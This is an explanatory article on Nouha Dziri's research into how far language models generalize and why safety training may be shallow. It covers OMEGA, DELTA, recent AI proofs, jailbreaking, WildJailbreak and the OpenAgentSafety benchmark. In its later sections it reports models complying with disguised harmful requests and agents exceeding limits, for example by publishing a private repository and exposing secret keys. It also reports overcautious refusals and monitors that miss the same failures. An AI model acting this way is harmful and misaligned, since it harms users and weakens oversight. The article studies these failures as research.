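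The warm-up failed on a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, where the model never produced a correct program. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a different method, by Qu, Setlur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, that gives the model the beginning of a solution during training.

DELTA also includes problems in which the model must write a program that predicts the path of a bouncing ball. The team trained Qwen3-4B on simple versions and tested it on the same three kinds of generalization as in OMEGA.

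| What the test problem required | OMEGA: gain from training | DELTA: score after training on bouncing-ball problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a harder version | 53 points on house puzzles, 8 in geometry | 50–75% on slightly harder problems, under 10% on much harder ones |
| Combining known skills | Mostly about 6 points or none | 60–70%, up from near zero |
| Finding a new method | Mostly near zero | Near zero |

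The two studies disagree about combining skills. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that this is easier in programming because a model can join the code that handles a moving box to the code that handles gravity, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new idea about how two skills fit together. The studies agree that training barely helps with problems that require new methods. In DELTA, these problems involved starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path forever.

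DELTA made Dziri less pessimistic. In the 2023 experiments, more training had not taught models a general procedure. By the 2026 keynote, Dziri held that reinforcement learning can either sharpen old skills or help models discover new ones, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty of the tasks. According to Bochman's notes, Dziri still said the gains shrink as tasks become more novel.

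### The call for smarter scaling

Dziri also argued in the keynote that the field relies too heavily on bigger models, more data and more computing power, and called for "smarter scaling" instead. The OMEGA paper uses the same phrase. In one of its experiments, strong models made dozens of attempts at a problem about distributing letters. This raised accuracy to nearly 100% on easy versions but left it at zero on the hardest, even though a standard algorithm could solve that version by tracking just 36 states.

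The paper suggests introducing combinations and new methods gradually during training, and giving models a way to detect when an approach has stalled and look for another. Dense rewards let a model learn more from each attempt. In the keynote's question session, Dziri compared them to a teacher who tells a student where a solution went wrong instead of just marking it incorrect.

Better training methods can still require a lot of computation. Each DELTA run used 16 high-end Nvidia chips for about three days per 1,000 steps, and the best-known result was mastery of a single type of puzzle. Dziri's o1 essay also quotes the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's conclusion from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform those that rely on clever design.

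### Two proofs from autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI models solved research problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These problems are a much harder test of novelty than OMEGA or DELTA, where the researchers already knew the answers.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point must get a colour and every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies even 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution. The proof implies that many practical optimization problems are hard to solve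 even approximately.

Proofs in this area often use codes, which represent a possible solution with so much redundancy that a few spot checks can expose errors. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the long code and short code that researchers already knew, and called it "alien craziness". Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, confirms the proof.

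The general strategy was more familiar, since finding a suitable error-correcting code was an established way to attack the problem. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students rushed out a proof of a weaker, related conjecture three weeks earlier, after hearing rumours about OpenAI's result. They too had constructed a new code, and Moshkovitz had hoped for a proof that used another, more natural one. The AI contributed a code that experts had not imagined. In OMEGA's terms, this goes beyond a harder version of a known problem, but it is not clearly a new method.

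The invariant subspace problem raises a similar question. A linear operator, such as a rotation, is a rule for moving the points of a space. When a globe spins, only the line through the poles stays where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a type of space with lengths and angles, must map some smaller closed subspace other than the zero point into itself.

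On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of its model Claude. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean version passed three separate proof checkers. Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

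The audit describes the operator as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. It also notes that mathematicians had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not exist. Looking for a counterexample was therefore a known strategy, but nobody had found one in a Hilbert space.

These proofs are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Dziri's claim, in which models can only rearrange methods they have seen. Any proof, including one by a person, can be described as a combination of known steps. If a code that surprises a leading expert counts as recombination, then recombination can produce a great deal of original mathematics.

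The weaker claim, that gains shrink as novelty grows, is harder to test with a list of solved problems. The test requires comparing success rates on more and less familiar problems, and the list leaves out the failures. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying in August 2026 that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting new conjectures. Brown added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success "yet". The Unique Games proof followed within two months, so reports of such failures can soon be out of date.

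It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the proofs. OMEGA and DELTA compared the same model before and after training, but the proofs show only what a finished system can do.

### What search and proof checkers contributed

Some researchers attribute recent successes partly to the software around the models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University points out that ordinary programs often guide AI models and verify their output. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models themselves perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. This resembles Dziri's account of models that string together remembered pieces of computation.

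Models can write convincing proofs that are wrong, so checking matters. Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that OpenAI's October manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that not all had Lean versions. According to Huxiu, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 the day after releasing them, because of a sign error.

But a proof checker can only accept or reject what it receives, so it cannot suggest a new code or operator. Search has a similar limit, since more attempts help only if the model has some chance of producing the right idea. Random guessing would have practically no chance of producing a long proof, so the model's success must come mostly from the quality of its guesses.

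Some results may not have needed a proof checker. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture using ideas from a distant field, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported. Asked whether the proof checker Lean had helped, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck replied that the model reasons as people do, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Outsiders cannot fully check this because OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, not the original.

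The proofs are strong evidence of extrapolation, one of Dziri's two proposed tests of reasoning, but little evidence of efficiency, the other, since a system can reach a new result inefficiently. They also fit a prediction in the o1 essay that search and reinforcement learning would do best where success is easy to measure. A formal proof is an extreme case because a computer can check every line. The doubts raised in the essay about fields without such a check remain unresolved.

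## From reasoning failures to safety failures

Nothing like a proof checker exists for the safety of an answer. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, then test it on requests they have thought of. In the 2026 ODSC keynote, Dziri argued that this training has the same weakness as training a model on multiplication. In Bochman's notes, the argument comes down to four steps:

1. A language model is reliable on problems close to its training data and unreliable on unfamiliar ones.
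2. It learns to refuse through the same kind of training, from examples.
3. Users, and attackers especially, send requests unlike those examples.
4. Refusals therefore fail on those requests.

Dziri concluded that safety behaviour is often shallow pattern recognition. Dziri had made this argument before 2026, in the essay *Current Paradigms of LLMs Safety Alignment are superficial*, published in September 2024, the same month as the o1 essay. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

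### How models learn to refuse

Most alignment work combines two methods, as Yung-Chen Tang explains in an article for the Technical University of Munich. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training favours the answers people prefer. According to *When AI Becomes Agentic* (Zambrano, 2026), Siva Reddy of McGill University reported at a Montreal workshop in November 2025 that supervised fine-tuning affects a model's values more than reinforcement learning does. That supports Dziri's comparison, since GPT-3 had also learned multiplication by imitating examples.

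In *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, an OpenAI researcher pointed out that pre-training text is far more varied than the examples used for safety training. A model can therefore understand a request that is too unlike those examples to trigger a refusal.

The comparison with multiplication also weakens here. GPT-3 gave useless answers to unfamiliar multiplication problems, whereas a model that fails to refuse often understands the request and answers it competently. Its ability has carried over to the new case without its restraint. A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that training produced refusals on familiar requests without teaching the intended rule. The post adds that models apparently recognize that such requests are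 bad even while complying. If so, Dziri's prediction still holds, but the failures don't come from a lack of understanding.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that safety training is shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they found that it can affect mainly the first few tokens of a model's response, so the model learns to start a refusal but not to avoid harmful content throughout an answer. Training that reached further into the response made models more robust against some common attacks. This finding supports the title of Dziri's essay more directly than it supports the four-step argument, because it concerns where in the answer the training takes effect, not how familiar the request is.

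*Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, an ICML 2025 paper by other researchers, instead attributes superficial safety to competing objectives that dilute what the model has learned about harm. A model that must both follow instructions and refuse harmful ones can get the balance wrong even on a familiar request. More varied safety data would help less if the cause is competing objectives rather than unfamiliar requests.

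Dziri's own work partly tests this argument. Her team found that models which refuse a plainly harmful request often comply when a user disguises it, a technique called jailbreaking. The team then built WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 training examples. Dziri (2024) reported in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* that training on it made models substantially safer with little effect on their general abilities. The argument predicts this improvement, because the training made unfamiliar requests familiar. It also predicts that attackers will find new disguises, and Dziri said in the keynote that they do.

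Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that attackers currently gain more from extra computing power than defenders do, but that larger models trained on attacks might eventually reverse this.

The argument can also become circular, since whenever a model fails to refuse a request, anyone can say the request must have been unfamiliar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that truly unfamiliar cases are hard to find for models trained on vast safety datasets. Their benchmark therefore comes with a restricted training set, so that researchers know which test cases are new to the model.

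### Models that reason before they answer

Refusals may have been shallow because earlier models had to decide immediately. In *Paradigms and Robustness*, the OpenAI researcher argued that a model which answers immediately has to interpret a request, follow instructions and judge safety all at once. A model that thinks first can draft an answer, check whether it is harmful and then decide. In OpenAI's tests, o1 models resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o. OpenAI has since developed deliberative alignment, which Tang describes as having the model reason about safety rules while it writes its response.

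This is a serious objection to Dziri's argument. A model that can apply a written rule to a new case does not need to have seen a similar one. Thinking models had already weakened Dziri's claims about long computations in much the same way.

The OpenAI researcher conceded, however, that the models were far from perfect, and that extra thinking may not help where the safety policy itself is unclear, for example where giving information becomes helping with a harmful task. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, a philosophical article, goes further and argues that even models that have learned to reason still lack a robust ability to recognise and resolve conflicts between norms. It compares them with people, whose ability to deliberate helps them resist similar manipulation.

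Dziri discussed the subject in May 2025 at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, in a talk called *Does Scaling Guarantee Trustworthy LLMs? The Hidden Costs of Reasoning LLMs*. Two months later, Dziri presented results showing that reasoning did not clearly make agents safer.

### OpenAgentSafety

In the abstract for a July 2025 workshop talk at ICML, Dziri reported that five leading models behaved unsafely in over half of the safety-critical tasks in OpenAgentSafety, a set of more than 350 tasks for testing agents. The OpenAgentSafety paper, which Dziri co-wrote (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025), covers seven models. The team apparently added Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 after the talk.

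Each agent works on an isolated computer with a command line, a file system, a browser and copies of office websites. It can also message colleagues and customers played by other language models. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o produce variations, and checked all 356 themselves. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk: security breaches, data loss, privacy breaches, unsafe code, financial loss, malicious content, legal violations and harmful decisions.

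In some tasks the user has bad intentions. In others the user is honest but a colleague or customer is not. In still others nobody means harm, but the easiest way to do the job is unsafe.

To judge safety, the team used a script to inspect the computer afterwards for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. The script misses failed attempts, so the team also used GPT-4.1 to check the record of each agent's reasoning and actions for unsafe behavior. The unsafe rates below count only the tasks in which an agent got far enough to encounter the danger.

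| Model | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Unsafe according to the script | Tasks where the agent never reached the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

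Claude Sonnet 4's rate drops from 49% to about 30% when measured against all 356 tasks. But GPT-4.1, the judge, undercounted unsafe behaviour. Two experts who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs found unsafe behaviour in 72%, while GPT-4.1 found it in 36%. GPT-4.1 often missed cases where an agent carried out an unsafe request without expressing agreement. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

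R1, which reasons before it answers, was no safer than V3. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, did worst. Better resistance to jailbreaks in a chat evidently does not guarantee that a model will use tools safely.

The two newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, did well by GPT-4.1's count but worst by the script's. More capable agents may be more likely to finish the unsafe actions they start. But the five older models scored within one percentage point of each other on the script's measure, so the newer models' worse scores could also come from a difference between the two rounds of testing.

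Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides the best support for Dziri's argument. It behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user but in 86% of tasks where nobody meant harm. Its training had taught it to refuse explicit malice, but that caution did not extend to dangers arising from the situation. Across the models, unsafe behaviour was also least common in tasks about malicious content, a traditional focus of safety training, and far more common in tasks about computer security. o3-mini was an exception to the pattern of caution with malicious users, behaving unsafely in 81% of those tasks.

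Some of the failures look more like misplaced helpfulness. Several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. GPT-4o put a secret access key directly into a program's code, which got the job done but left the key exposed. The agents may have failed because the situations were unfamiliar, or because they prioritized finishing the job over security. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not train a model on similar tasks and test it again.

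On an isolated computer, researchers can watch an agent run real commands and do real damage without hurting anyone. The results cannot show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to elicit harmful behavior. The study also did not measure how often human employees would make the same mistakes.

### Capable agents that ignore limits

The agents that made a private repository public knew how to change its settings, but they wrongly treated a fired employee's request as authorization. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its respect for limits does not, explains this better than the idea that models simply do badly in unfamiliar situations.

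Another possible cause is training that rewards agents for finishing tasks, which could teach them to treat any restriction as an obstacle.

If agents work around restrictions because the restrictions are unfamiliar, training them on many kinds of restriction should largely fix the problem. If the cause is instead the pressure to finish, agents may keep doing it even in familiar settings, and get better at it as they become more capable. In either case, better reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which Dziri's work on reinforcement learning aims for, would not by itself make agents safer and could also help them find ways around restrictions.

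### Hidden harms and ambiguity

Dziri's IVADO lecture, at the same Montreal workshop where Reddy spoke, was about the move from chatbots to agents. According to Zambrano's recap, Dziri asked how developers can make models safe while keeping them useful, and how they can detect hidden harms in tasks that appear benign. OpenAgentSafety shows why detecting hidden harms matters, since a filter that looks for malicious requests can't catch harms that arise when the user is honest.

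Dziri also warned of social risks, including over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment to it, job losses and a "collapse of thought". These risks do not depend on the argument about unfamiliar requests, since people could rely too much on a chatbot that never makes a mistake, or become attached to one that refuses every harmful request. Evidence for them has to come from studies of users rather than tests of models.

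Dziri also warned in the lecture that careless optimization for open-ended objectives can lead to miscalibrated behaviour. This is closer to the idea that agents learn to finish tasks by any means than to the idea that they fail on unfamiliar ones.

Dziri's closing advice was to embrace ambiguity rather than pretend it doesn't exist. Otherwise, as in an example from the Ai2 post, a user can ask how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program, and an overcautious model refuses to give instructions for violence. An agent that cannot tell what a user means can ask. Jacob Andreas of MIT told the same workshop that, in early results, agents that asked questions discovered users' intentions better than agents that followed instructions in the usual way.

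### Safety work before and after release

Dziri argued in the keynote that developers should work on safety from pre-training through post-training, not only in a last round of training before release. After release, they should continue with monitoring, stress tests and new defences.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a similar approach. It came out of an April 2025 conference, for which the Singapore Conference on AI lists Dziri as a contributor and as "Safety Lead" at the Allen Institute. It has dozens of authors, so it does not represent Dziri's views in particular. Its abstract, on Mila's *Nouha Dziri* page, divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. The *Consensus* calls this defence in depth, meaning one layer of protection can catch what another misses.

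Extra safety layers help less when they miss the same requests. Suppose a model's refusals, a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of harmful requests. Only 0.1% get past all three if the misses are independent, but 10% do if all three miss the same unfamiliar requests. Dziri's argument gives a reason to worry about such overlap, because filters and monitors are often language models too and learn from similar examples. The benchmark from Feng and colleagues tests whether monitors can detect failures in unfamiliar situations.

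### Open safety tools and misuse

Dziri has also called for safety research that anyone can use and check. In the Ai2 post, Dziri said that economic and military pressure to advance AI would probably outpace efforts to make it safe, and presented the institute's free datasets and tools as a way for researchers and companies to work together.

One of these tools, WildGuard, is a small language model that judges whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It checks for refusals separately because refusing to explain how to stop a Python process, for example, is harmless but still a mistake. Dziri's team trained and tested WildGuard with 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 categories of risk. It matched GPT-4 across the three tasks and beat it by up to 4.8% at spotting disguised harmful requests. Anyone could therefore run a filter about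 as good as a leading commercial model of the time at little cost.

Openness also makes Dziri's argument easier to test. Researchers need to know what a model trained on to tell whether it fails because a request is unfamiliar. Ai2 publishes the training data for OLMo, its open language model, while most leading companies keep theirs secret.

The main risk comes from releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who has them can train the model further. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* argues that users can probably undo the safety training in an open model, because that training uses thousands of times less computing power than pre-training. Qi and colleagues note that even further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

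Safety training is still worth doing in an open model. Normal Tech's *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that this training is mainly useful for protecting everyday users, most of whom don't want to remove it. A determined attacker can remove it, and the danger then depends on what the model can do without its refusals.

The case for openness is therefore strongest for safety datasets, filters and small models. Attackers can study an open filter for gaps, but defenders can find and fix the same gaps, and the filter gives attackers little new ability to cause harm. The case is weaker for the weights of a model that could substantially help with a serious attack, because a developer cannot recall them after release.
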